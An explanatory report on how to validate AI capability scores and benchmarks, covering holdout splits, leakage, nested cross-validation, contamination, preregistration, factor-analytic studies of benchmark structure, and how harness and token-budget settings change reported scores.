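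To hold back a whole benchmark, the evaluator removes it, refits the score and checks whether the new score predicts the models' results on it. A successful prediction is weak evidence if a very similar benchmark remains in the fit. CAISI's suite for DeepSeek V4 Pro included three mathematics competitions, and predicting results on one from the other two shows little more than predicting results on half of a benchmark's questions from the other half. Removing all the mathematics at once is a harder test, but a failure is more difficult to interpret, because the score may be poor or mathematics may be a separate ability that no general score could predict.

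### Models, families and dates

When an evaluator holds back models at random, closely related models usually end up on both sides of the split. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026), which covers 34 models from ten laboratories, avoids this by holding back one laboratory at a time. It fits a line relating software engineering scores to GPQA scores for the other nine laboratories' models, then uses the line to predict the GPQA scores of the held-back laboratory's models.

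Company names are an imperfect guide to model family, however. The coding company Cursor built its own model on top of a Chinese open-weight model, so holding out Cursor's results would still leave the original model's results in the fit. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) has the same problem. It holds out one family at a time but identifies families by model name, so modified copies with uninformative names stay in the training data. The paper acknowledges that this understates how much worse predictions are for an unseen family.

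Holding back results from after a cutoff date comes closest to how people use a score, because they fit it to existing models and apply it to new ones. The cutoff has to apply to everything, including the choice of benchmarks. An evaluator who picks benchmarks in 2026 and then uses 2024 data to predict the results of 2025 models already knows which benchmarks turned out to be useful. A cutoff date also doesn't remove the family problem, because most new frontier models are successors to models used to fit the score. If there are enough new models, the evaluator should report results for established developers and newcomers separately.

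### How leakage happens

Leakage is a common mistake in which information from the validation set reaches the score before the test. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) cites a survey that had counted 648 affected papers in 30 scientific fields by mid-2024.

Suppose an evaluator has results for 40 models on 20 benchmarks and plans to test an index on ten of the models. Leakage can first occur when the evaluator standardises the results. If they calculate each benchmark's mean and standard deviation from all 40 models, the ten test models' results affect the scale. The evaluator can prevent this by calculating both from the other 30 models and applying them unchanged to the ten.

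Next, the evaluator chooses which benchmarks to include. If they pick the benchmarks that agree best with the criterion across all 40 models, they will favour benchmarks that happen to agree with it on the ten test models.

The same thing happens if the evaluator runs a factor analysis on the full table and splits the models afterwards, because the loadings then already reflect the test models' results. The problem is worse when the evaluator holds back benchmarks instead of models, because the factor then includes the benchmark it should predict. Even an equal-weight average of ten unrelated benchmarks has a correlation of about 0.32 ($1/\sqrt{10}$) with each of them, if their results are equally spread out.

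Finally, the evaluator may split a table by row when they should split it by model. In the table behind Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, Claude Opus 4.6 has at least five rows, one for each reasoning setting, all with the same ECI of 155.28. If someone assigned each of those five rows to one of two groups by coin toss, the model would have a 94% chance of appearing in both. A procedure that only copied the model's ECI from one group would then predict it exactly in the other.

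Roth measured the effect of such mistakes on 2,047 ordinary prediction datasets by running each analysis once correctly and once with a single error. Standardising on all the data changed the c statistic by no more than 0.005. Choosing among several prediction models by their test results raised it by 0.040 on average, and duplicated rows raised it by more than 0.07 in extreme cases.

These datasets had a median of about 1,900 rows, whereas an AI evaluator may have 40. The bias from standardising and the gain from lucky choices both shrink with more rows, so they are probably larger in AI evaluation. Roth also held back only rows, never whole columns, so the small effects he found for standardising and principal components don't apply to an evaluator who holds back benchmarks.

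### A useless score that passes its test

Suppose an evaluator wants a score that measures how good models are at office work. A panel of managers has ranked five models, which the evaluator sets aside as the test set. The 40 candidate benchmarks are unrelated to office work and to each other, so each one ranks the five models in random order.

Five models can be arranged in 120 orders. One of these matches the managers' ranking exactly, and four more differ from it only by swapping two neighbours. All five have a rank correlation of at least 0.9 with the managers' ranking. The chance that a given benchmark does this well is therefore 5 in 120, or 1 in 24. The chance that at least one of the 40 does is:

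$$1 - \left(\tfrac{23}{24}\right)^{40} \approx 0.82$$

An evaluator who tries all 40 benchmarks on the five test models and keeps the best one can usually report a correlation of 0.9 or more "on held-out models". If they had chosen the benchmark using five other models and tested it once, the expected correlation would have been zero, with about a 4% chance of reaching 0.9.

Real benchmarks are related to one another, so 40 of them offer fewer independent chances than this. But an evaluator can also adjust weights, drop outliers and change the scaling, and each of these adds chances.

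### Nested cross-validation and the final test

The evaluator still has to choose the benchmarks, and may not have enough models to hold back half of them. In ordinary cross-validation, they would hold back each model family in turn, average the errors and pick the design with the lowest average. But the lowest average among many designs is probably low partly by luck, so reporting it would probably understate the error.

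Nested cross-validation puts the choice of design inside the test. With six families, A to F, it works like this:

1. Set family A aside.
2. Compare the candidate designs on B to F, by holding back each of these five families in turn and predicting it from the other four.
3. Refit the best design to B to F, predict family A once, and record the error.
4. Repeat the whole process with B set aside, then C, and so on, and average the six recorded errors.

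In each round, the evaluator has to standardise, choose benchmarks and fit factors afresh. The result estimates how well the evaluator's method for making scores works on an unseen family. It does not test one particular score, because the chosen benchmarks may differ between rounds.

The final score therefore needs its own test, and the evaluator has to freeze the benchmarks, the weights, the scaling constants and the rule for missing results before running it. If they look at the outcome, adjust a weight and test again, they have used the validation set for development, and the second result is no better evidence than the 0.9 in the example above. Roth describes a method by Dwork and colleagues that allows several looks at the same holdout by limiting how much each look reveals, but prefers to allow only one. That seems better for AI scores too, because the validation sets are so small.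 If the score fails, the evaluator can publish the failure, revise the score and test it on the next few models, which usually come out soon.

### Unseen by whom?

In AI evaluation, "held-out" can mean that a test was not used to build the score or that the models' developers have not seen it. CAISI calls PortBench held-out in the second sense, because it has not published the tasks. But PortBench is part of the suite behind CAISI's capability scale, so it cannot be used to validate that scale. A well-known public benchmark that was left out of a score can be used to test that score, but some developers may have trained on its questions.

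An evaluator needs both kinds of independence. If a developer trains heavily on public tests, its models will score well both on the public benchmarks in the index and on those held back for validation. The index will then appear to predict well, but it may fail to predict performance on work that nobody has turned into a public test.

Contamination, in the strict sense, means that test items or their answers were in a model's training data. Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without using any of its items, for example by training it on similar tasks or by releasing whichever version scores highest. Searching the training data for copied items won't detect this tuning, and outsiders usually can't search the data.

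Researchers have tried to infer from a model's behaviour whether it saw particular items in training, with limited success. *Keep Evaluation Fair* (2026) compares several such methods on code benchmarks. The paper's own method had an average precision of 0.67 and an average recall of 0.65. This means that, on average, about a third of the items it flagged had not been in the training data, and it missed about a third of the items that had. That may be accurate enough to raise suspicion about a benchmark, but not to decide which items to remove.

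The alternative is to keep the test private, although private tests tend to become less private over time. CAISI says the ARC-AGI-2 set it used is called "semi-private" because a limited number of third parties may have seen the tasks. An evaluator can run an open-weight model on their own servers, but to test a closed model they normally have to send the questions to its developer's service and trust the developer not to keep them.

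### Two months behind or eight?

The choice of tests can change how far a model appears to lag behind the frontier. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which put it two months behind. On the suite that CAISI had fixed in advance, it performed about as well as the older GPT-5, which put it eight months behind. That suite included a non-public ARC-AGI-2 set and PortBench, a non-public test in which a model has to rewrite command-line tools in a different programming language.

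The six-month difference can't be used to measure contamination because it could have other causes. DeepSeek may have chosen to report tests on which its model scored well, or tuned the model to well-known tests. The model may also be worse at the kinds of work that CAISI added.

CAISI's results give some support to more than one of these explanations. In software engineering, DeepSeek trailed Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 16 on PortBench, as we would expect if it had been tuned to the public test. But it also trailed by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI built from challenges on a university's cybersecurity platform and does not list among its held-out tests. Weakness at hacking seems at least as likely an explanation for that gap. To distinguish between the explanations, someone would have to write two sets of tasks to the same specification, publish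 one, and see whether later models improve more on the published set.

Because part of CAISI's evidence is private, outsiders can't check whether the PortBench tasks are fair, whether the grading contains errors, or whether the tasks happen to suit American models. CAISI plans to publish a detailed description of PortBench and of its methods. It mentions its advance commitment in a single sentence and does not say when it made that commitment. A dated public record would have taken very little effort and would have shown the timing.

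CAISI is also a US government body comparing American models with Chinese ones. The Decoder's news report *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that the Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly constant gap between the two countries while CAISI's figures show a widening one. This is a good reason to check CAISI's results against another source, although a constant gap could still be eight months long.

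Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has also assessed cyber capability. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, a model about five months older, on 70 separate tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was about seven months older. Like CAISI, UK AISI is a government body, and the two have worked together, for example on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Even so, UK AISI's results make it less likely that CAISI's choices produced the whole lag.

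Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a smaller figure. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

These figures cover different groups of models. CAISI's eight-month figure compares one Chinese model with American ones. Epoch's figure compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country, and is an average over several months. Epoch's table includes open-weight models from Google and OpenAI, and a closed model from the Chinese company Alibaba that is available only as an online service.

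The tests differ as well. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. That would turn four months into nearly eight, but the match with CAISI's figure may be a coincidence because the populations are so different. The post also warns that private benchmarks may exaggerate the gap, because their owners often run open models through outside hosting companies that may serve a degraded version. This matters less for CAISI's figure, since CAISI served DeepSeek's model itself.

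Some of the disagreement may come from how evaluators convert points into months. Epoch AI compares its 8-point gap to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those two models came out more than eight months apart, yet Epoch puts the lag at four months. Both figures can be right if the best closed models improved in jumps and one passed the open models' current level only four months earlier. An evaluator who chooses a definition of "lag" after seeing the results can therefore pick from a wide range of answers.

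### What to fix in advance and what to publish

Evaluators rarely publish a plan beforehand. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 reported results on 635 benchmarks, and none of the benchmark records linked to a preregistration (a dated public plan). At least one setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the results. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and their results differed by more than a 5% threshold in about half of them.

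Results can be impossible to compare when their settings aren't reported. LLaMA 65B, an older model from Meta, has reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, because the test was run with different software (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026). *Every Eval Ever*, the paper that gives this example, offers a shared file format that records who ran an evaluation and with what settings, with an optional file for the result on each item.

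Item-level results are particularly useful for checking a score. A benchmark total can't show whether a model improved or had already seen some of the questions. With item-level results, an outsider can remove suspect questions and recalculate the score, or repeat the holdout test with a different split. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should release item-level data by default, and introduces a repository of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

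Publishing the questions makes contamination easier. For a private test, the evaluator can release each question's results under a code number and withhold its text until they retire the test.

Before anyone on the team sees a validation result, the evaluator should publish a dated plan that fixes:

- the claim, the models it covers, and the result that would count as failure
- the validation benchmarks, with their versions, prompts and graders
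- the model configurations, the cutoff date, and the rule for grouping models into families
- the complete score, including its benchmarks, weights, scaling constants and treatment of missing results
- the measure of success, and a simple alternative that the score has to beat, such as a prediction from the release date alone
- the rules for excluding failed runs, and how often anyone may look at the validation set
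- for a private test, a cryptographic fingerprint of the items, so that an auditor can later confirm that nobody changed them

Afterwards, the evaluator should publish:

- every planned result, including the failures, and every departure from the plan
- the result on each item, with the exact input, the model's response and the settings, or with a code number where the text has to stay private
- who ran each test, and which developers or other outsiders could have seen the private items
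- the code that turns the item results into the final score

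## How well do capability scores predict benchmarks they were not built on?

A summary score is of little use if it describes only the benchmarks that went into it. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tested how well a score built from some benchmarks predicts results on another, using a copy of Artificial Analysis' public leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The copy had usable results for 421 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, but the predictions cover only the 96 with scores on all twelve.

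Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work, and Zhu calls them economic. GDPval covers professional tasks and rates models by comparing their outputs head to head. Terminal-Bench v2.1 has models work at a computer's command line, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking have them use tools to help a simulated customer. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and instruction following. Zhu wanted to know whether the economic benchmarks measure something that a general score doesn't.

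### Leaving out one benchmark at a time

With GDPval as the hidden benchmark, the test works like this:

1. Remove GDPval from the table and divide the 96 configurations into five groups.
2. Set one group aside. Use the other four groups to work out how to summarise the remaining eleven benchmarks, for example as a mean or as a few factors.
3. On the same four groups, fit an equation that converts the summary into a GDPval score.
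4. Use the equation to predict GDPval scores for the group set aside, and record the errors.
5. Repeat this for each group, then for each of the other benchmarks.

The summary leaves out GDPval, but step 3 needs some models' GDPval results to work out what GDPval score a given average corresponds to. The test therefore can't show how well a score would predict a new benchmark that no model has taken. The groups are also random, so related models end up on both sides of the split.

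The table shows the average results for the four economic benchmarks. R² is the share of the variation between models that the predictions account for. It is 0% if the predictions do no better than giving every model the average score, and negative if they do worse. The typical error is measured in standard deviations of scores on the hidden benchmark.

| Information used | R² | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
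| Release timing and scale | 46% | 0.74 |
| Plain mean of the other eleven benchmarks | 77% | 0.47 |
| First factor only | 11% | 0.95 |
| Three factors | 81% | 0.43 |
| Three factors and details of the model | 80% | 0.44 |

The plain mean of the benchmark scores, once they are on a common scale, accounts for 77% of the variation. A model's release timing and scale account for 46% without using any test results. Reporting that a new index explains half of the variation in some benchmark is therefore not very informative unless the evaluator also shows how much these simple baselines explain.

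The 77% also depends on how much the models differ. Suppose a buyer is choosing among models whose scores are half as spread out as those of the 96. If the prediction errors stay the same size, the plain mean will explain about 10% of the variation in their scores, and the three factors about 25%. Zhu makes the related point that a leaderboard of models released months apart ranks them largely along an axis that tracks release date, and recommends that buyers compare models from the same period.

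The result for the first factor is surprising, because this factor accounts for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. The likely reason is how the factor scores were calculated. The three factors overlap a great deal, and the version of the scores used for prediction in effect removes from each factor what it shares with the other two. The first factor has therefore probably lost most of the general ability that makes the mean predict so well.

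The published figures show that Zhu's main comparison is between three factors and the mean, although one passage describes it as three factors against the first factor alone. Zhu reports an advantage of 0.037 in mean squared error for three factors. This matches the root-mean-square errors of 0.474 for the mean and 0.433 for three factors, since 0.474² − 0.433² = 0.037. Against the first factor alone, the advantage would have been about 0.7.

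### Do several factors predict better than one average?

The 95% interval for the advantage runs from 0.019 to 0.055, and the result barely changed when Zhu kept only one configuration of each base model. The three factors predicted GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1 and τ³-Banking better than the mean did. They also did better on τ²-Bench, but that difference could be due to chance.

However, the advantage depends on the kind of equation used in step 3. It appeared with ridge regression and elastic net, two linear methods that multiply each input by a weight and add the results. Random forests and gradient boosting, which sort models into groups by a series of thresholds, predicted better from the mean, by much larger margins (0.23 and 0.18). Zhu fixed the hypotheses in advance but not the method, and reported ridge regression as the main result because it had the lowest error.

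Zhu notes that the tree-based methods were less accurate to begin with and got worse when given three inputs and only 96 models. This explanation seems reasonable, because a linear method can easily add three factors back together to recover general ability, whereas a tree has to approximate the sum with many separate splits. The reversal means that 96 models are too few for some methods to use the extra information, though the information is probably there.

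Even with linear methods, the result is weak evidence that economic benchmarks measure something special. When Zhu hid one of them, the other three remained as predictors. Terminal-Bench Hard also remained a predictor when Terminal-Bench v2.1 was hidden, because Zhu had classed Terminal-Bench Hard as scientific coding, although the original plan counted it as economic. Zhu describes hiding all the economic benchmarks at once as a sharper test but did not run it. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average (0.048) than for the economic ones.

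An equal-weight mean is also only one possible single score. Zhu did not include the ECI, CAISI's scale or Artificial Analysis' own index in the comparison, so the 77% is a baseline they would have to beat, not a validation result for any of them.

### Why the structural test gave the opposite answer

Zhu also tested whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own, using parallel analysis. This method compares the real table with random tables of the same size and keeps only the factors that are stronger than chance would produce. A factor's strength is its eigenvalue, which is the number of benchmarks' worth of variation it accounts for.

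Parallel analysis of the twelve benchmarks kept only one factor. The eigenvalues add up to 12, and the largest was 9.53, far above the 1.79 that random tables rarely exceed. The second largest was 0.91, below the 1.57 needed to keep a second factor. The result was the same after Zhu removed the trend over time from every benchmark. Zhu reports that the plan's prediction of a separate economic factor failed.

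The structural test found no economic factor, while the predictive test found that several factors predict economic benchmarks better than one average does. Both results can be right because the tests measure different things. For example, the two Terminal-Bench versions are very similar, so giving extra weight to one will improve predictions of the other, even if command-line skill is far too small a part of the whole table to count as a factor.

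The structural test was also very hard for a second factor to pass. The first factor accounts for 9.53 of the 12, which leaves 2.47 for all the others. A second factor needed to reach 1.57, or 64% of that remainder. The actual second factor had 37%, which is not negligible. When one factor dominates a set of benchmarks, parallel analysis can easily miss a smaller but real one.

Zhu then extracted three factors anyway, as an exploratory step. All four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor. But AA-Omniscience, a test of broad knowledge that penalises made-up answers, loaded on it more strongly (0.69) than τ³-Banking (0.54) or τ²-Bench (0.50). If this is a real factor, "economic" is probably the wrong name for it.

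Zhu recommends that benchmark makers run both tests and say which one their benchmark passed. This is good advice, but passing only the predictive test means little when the predictors include a near-copy of the benchmark.

### What the general factor consists of

Researchers have found a dominant general factor across very different sets of models and tasks. In Kearns's data, which cover 4,395 open models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 reasoning and language tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation, close to Zhu's 74.5%. This factor explains why a plain mean predicts so well. It doesn't show that the factor is an ability, because anything that raises all the scores together will produce one.

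Release date is one candidate. In Zhu's data, it accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor (R² = 0.505). After Zhu removed the time trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share of the common variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points was just short of the 15 Zhu had predicted, but its 95% interval runs from −5 to 33, so its true size is very uncertain. With one configuration per base model, the drop was 24 points.

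Many newer models really are more capable because they have better training methods and data, so the part of a score that follows release date should not be removed as an error. But a score that mostly reflects release date is of little use to a buyer, who can look the date up.

The other possible explanation for the dominant factor is model size. Kearns found that the number of parameters accounted for 47% of the variation in the factor, and concluded that the factor is best explained as a proxy for size. But when Kearns statistically removed the effect of size from each task, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement between tasks but not most of it.

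Kearns also built a statistical model in which an AI model's size influences several capabilities, which in turn influence its results. In this statistical model, the general factor split into two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a third with 14%. The scores were also converted to a scale similar to log-odds, and a version with the same conversion but no information about size gave almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%). The split therefore came mainly from the change of scale and is not strong evidence that the general factor was only size. The new factors also still correlated with size.

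Zhu could not repeat this analysis for frontier models because most of their developers do not publish parameter counts. For the 58 configurations with estimates of training compute, controlling for both compute and date did not reduce the first factor's share any further than controlling for date alone. Newer models also tend to be larger, so the effects of date and size are hard to separate.

### Predicting strong models from weaker ones

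The idea of predicting performance on new tasks from a few dimensions of benchmark results goes back to Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational scaling laws and the predictability of language model performance* (2024). As Kearns describes the method, they reduced the results of 77 models on seven benchmarks to three principal components, the first of which accounted for about 80% of the variation. The components predicted performance on more complex tasks better than model size or training compute did. They fitted the equations to weaker models and used them to predict the performance of stronger ones, which is roughly what forecasting the next generation requires.

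Kearns tested this approach on the 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks. It hid each task in turn, extracted five capabilities from the other 18, fitted an equation to the 80% of models with the lowest scores on the hidden task, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The table compares the prediction errors of Kearns's method, principal components and model size alone. These are mean squared errors on the converted scale, so they are not comparable with Zhu's.

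| Hidden task | Kearns's factors | Principal components | Size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penguins in a table | 0.08 | 0.09 | 1.11 |
| Logical deduction | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.33 |
| Web of lies | 4.84 | 5.50 | 7.08 |
| Temporal sequences | 5.88 | 10.09 | 25.29 |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 1.16 | 1.47 | 3.56 |

Both sets of capabilities predicted much better than model size did. There is little evidence that Kearns's factors are better than principal components. The factors had a lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks, but one task, temporal sequences, produced 70% of the difference in average error. Kearns reports that the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), but that test treats the two lists of errors as unrelated. A test that pairs the errors by task is more suitable. On the published figures it gives p of about 0.18, which is still not significant.

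The differences between tasks are much larger than the differences between the two methods. Penguins in a table, which asks about attributes in a structured list, is easy to predict because other tasks require almost the same skill. Temporal sequences belongs to a group of tasks that require tracking a changing situation over several steps. Kearns found that mostly the largest models had the capability behind this group. Results from weaker models are therefore little help in predicting how the best models will do. This is a serious problem for using scores as early warning of new abilities, because forecasts are worst for abilities that only the strongest models have.

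All 19 tasks are multiple-choice and come from one benchmark. They may therefore predict each other better than they would predict a test in another format, as the shared answer formats in Desai and colleagues' data suggest.

### Laboratories and families that were not in the fit

Prediction gets harder when a model comes from a developer whose models were not used to fit the predictions. For each of the four developers with at least three models, *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* held back that developer's models and predicted their GPQA-Diamond scores from their SWE-Bench Verified scores. The predictions missed by an average of 6.5 percentage points for OpenAI, 7.3 for Google, 10.6 for DeepSeek and 12.4 for Anthropic. The average of these four errors, 9.2 points, is slightly larger than the 9.1-point gap between the highest and lowest GPQA-Diamond scores among the study's five best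 coding models.

The errors were partly systematic. In the fit to all the laboratories, Anthropic's models scored an average of 6.9 points lower on GPQA-Diamond than their coding results implied, while Google's scored 5.5 points higher. Predictions based only on other laboratories' models would therefore have tended to overestimate the scientific reasoning of Anthropic's models.

Guessing the average GPQA-Diamond score for every model would probably have done about as well as the prediction, which missed by 9.2 points. This suggests that the coding score was little or no help in predicting a new laboratory's results. The correlation between the two benchmarks was 0.72 and the fitted line had a typical error of 8.2 points, which together imply that GPQA-Diamond scores in the sample had a standard deviation of about 12 points. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, guessing the average would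 have missed by about 9 points. The comparison is rough because scores from these four laboratories may vary more or less than scores in the whole sample.

The paper also reports that five models released after its data cutoff fell within its 95% prediction interval. This is a weak test, because the interval is about 32 points wide. For a model that scores 80% on SWE-Bench Verified, the predicted range on GPQA-Diamond runs from 71% to beyond 100%, so nearly any strong model would fall within it. The study uses mostly self-reported results. It also predicts each benchmark from only one other, and a score that combines many benchmarks should predict better.

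Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran a more demanding test on 23 open-weight models from six families. They asked whether four well-known benchmarks of commonsense reasoning predict results on eight other tasks that should require it, such as recognising sarcasm or working out what someone wrongly believes. They fitted each prediction on five families and tested it on the sixth. To control for general ability, they checked whether the commonsense benchmarks improved on a baseline that used model size and results on three benchmarks of other abilities.

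The commonsense scores helped most on two of the eight tasks. Adding them to the baseline raised R² from −0.28 to 0.48 for False Beliefs and from 0.04 to 0.45 for TRIP, which tests whether a sequence of physical events is plausible. These figures are for accuracy and are probably a little too high, because they use whichever combination of commonsense benchmarks worked best. Predictions for Presupposition, a task about what a sentence takes for granted, were also somewhat better than guessing the average. For three more tasks, predictions were better than guessing the average on only one of the two measures of success, or only one measure was usable. For sarcasm and for CEI, a test of inferring a speaker's emotions, every prediction was worse than guessing the average.

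The gain on False Beliefs is less impressive than it looks, because the baseline was worse than useless for unseen families. Two of the three control benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond and a set of questions on advanced mathematics and logic. Some of the 23 models are small and old and probably score close to chance on these, so the results would be a poor measure of their general ability. The commonsense benchmarks may then have helped only because they measure general ability better in weak models. When Gevers and Daelemans controlled for size, family and the three benchmarks together, no correlation between a commonsense benchmark and a task remained statistically significant, although with 23 models only a very strong correlation could have remained so.

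Some of the failures may also be due to the tasks. After the researchers removed ambiguous questions, CEI had only 31 left. If a model gets half of them right, its accuracy has a standard error of 9 percentage points, and no capability score can predict that noise.

Even so, the results suggest that a benchmark's label is a poor guide to choosing a model. Benchmarks predicted tasks in their own area, such as social or physical reasoning, no better than tasks in other areas. A model's rank on a commonsense benchmark differed from its rank on one of the eight tasks by an average of six places out of 23, compared with 7.7 if the models were shuffled at random.

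Revising the benchmarks to fix known flaws did not help either. Gevers and Daelemans also tested versions with questions removed or reworded, and found that most ranked the models much as the originals did. The exception was WinoWhat, which they had created with two colleagues by paraphrasing WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous word refers to. WinoWhat's correlation with False Beliefs was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande. WinoGrande's correlation may be high partly because it shares some quirk with the False Beliefs task, or the paraphrasing may have added noise.

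### How the ECI has done

Ho and colleagues report that the formula behind the ECI reproduces benchmark scores well, with an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. They calculated these values on the same scores they used to fit the formula. The fit adjusted 255 numbers (179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes) to match 1,324 scores, so it would have reproduced some of the noise as well. The R² values show that one dimension can summarise the table, but they can't be compared with Zhu's 77%, which comes from predictions for models outside the fit.

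A check closer to a held-out test uses time horizons, which were not among the 38 benchmarks. A model's time horizon, as measured by the organisation METR, is the time a human would need for tasks the model completes at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from estimated capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with 0.75 for predictions from GPQA-Diamond alone and a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

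This result is encouraging and supports the idea that an aggregate usually predicts better than a single benchmark. Six of the 18 benchmarks predicted better than the aggregate, but each had results for at most 13 of the models, and high correlations are more likely to occur by chance in such small samples. The aggregate had results for about twice as many, so the test group contained only about ten models. Capability and time horizons have also risen steadily, so release date alone might predict time horizons quite well. The R² of 0.85 would be more persuasive if it were reported alongside the R² for release date alone.

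Ho and colleagues also checked whether the trend in their scores would have predicted later progress. Extending the trend among leading models as it stood at the start of September 2024 slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose that date because it came just before reasoning models arrived, which made it a hard case. However, this only tests predictions of how fast the best scores rise, and those could be accurate even if the scores predict individual benchmarks badly.

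The code is public, so outsiders could run a leave-one-benchmark-out test of the index itself that also holds out whole model families. They should report results for the plain mean and the release date alongside those for the index.

### Predicting success on a single question

All of these methods need results from some models on the new benchmark before they can predict the results of others. ADeLe, introduced by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, avoids this by using ratings of the questions themselves. An automated procedure rates every question on 18 demands, such as how much reasoning or knowledge it requires. The researchers then use a model's successes and failures on rated questions to determine how well it performs at different levels of each demand, and from this they predict whether it will answer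 a new question correctly.

On 15 language models, ADeLe predicted success better than methods that work directly from the text of a question, especially on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. An overall score is least informative on such unfamiliar tasks. An index can show the purchasing agency that one model is generally stronger than another, but its score is the same for a simple form and a complicated appeal. The agency could use ADeLe to rate both kinds of case and get a different prediction for each.

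ADeLe gives each model a profile of many numbers rather than a single index, so it can't produce a simple ranking. Its predictions also depend on how the questions are rated, and a question may be difficult for a reason that none of the 18 demands covers. Each new model still has to answer a set of rated questions before anyone can predict how it will do on others.

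## Does a score mean the same thing for a new version or another family of models?

People who rely on a validation study usually want to know about a system it did not cover, such as the next version, a rival's model, or the same model with different settings. The study's results apply to that system only if the evaluator knows which system produced each score, and if equally able models can be expected to get the same score on the test.

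### One name, many configurations

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9% (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

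The scores come from different scaffolds, which ARC Prize calls harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
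| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the reasoning effort changed scores by up to 45 points in the Standard harness but only about 3 points in the other harness. In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with low reasoning. An evaluator therefore can't convert a score from one configuration to another by adding a fixed number of points.

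OpenAI had the same problem with its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages from long games. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old messages raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI benefits from a higher score, but it uses these settings in its own products, and ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

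Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage made this mistake. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

Neither of Astra's scores is wrong. The Standard harness is better for comparing developers, while the other is more useful to OpenAI's customers who want to know what they can get from the model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. He concedes that using different settings for different developers may make comparisons less fair, but considers this acceptable if evaluators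 report the settings and the cost. Someone assessing misuse should use the strongest configuration an attacker could put together, regardless of either convention.

Two models with the same name can also have different weights. UK AISI tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). The newer version was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks, so a cyber score labelled only "Mythos Preview" is ambiguous. A developer can also update the model behind an online service without renaming it, and customers cannot inspect the weights.

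### Larger token budgets and newer models

McFadyen and colleagues, who mostly work at UK AISI, measured how much scores rise when models can use more tokens. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks, and added existing data from two cyber tests. On the five benchmarks, a model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half of the attempts it was told whether each answer was correct. An attempt generally counted as a success if any answer was correct.

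| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
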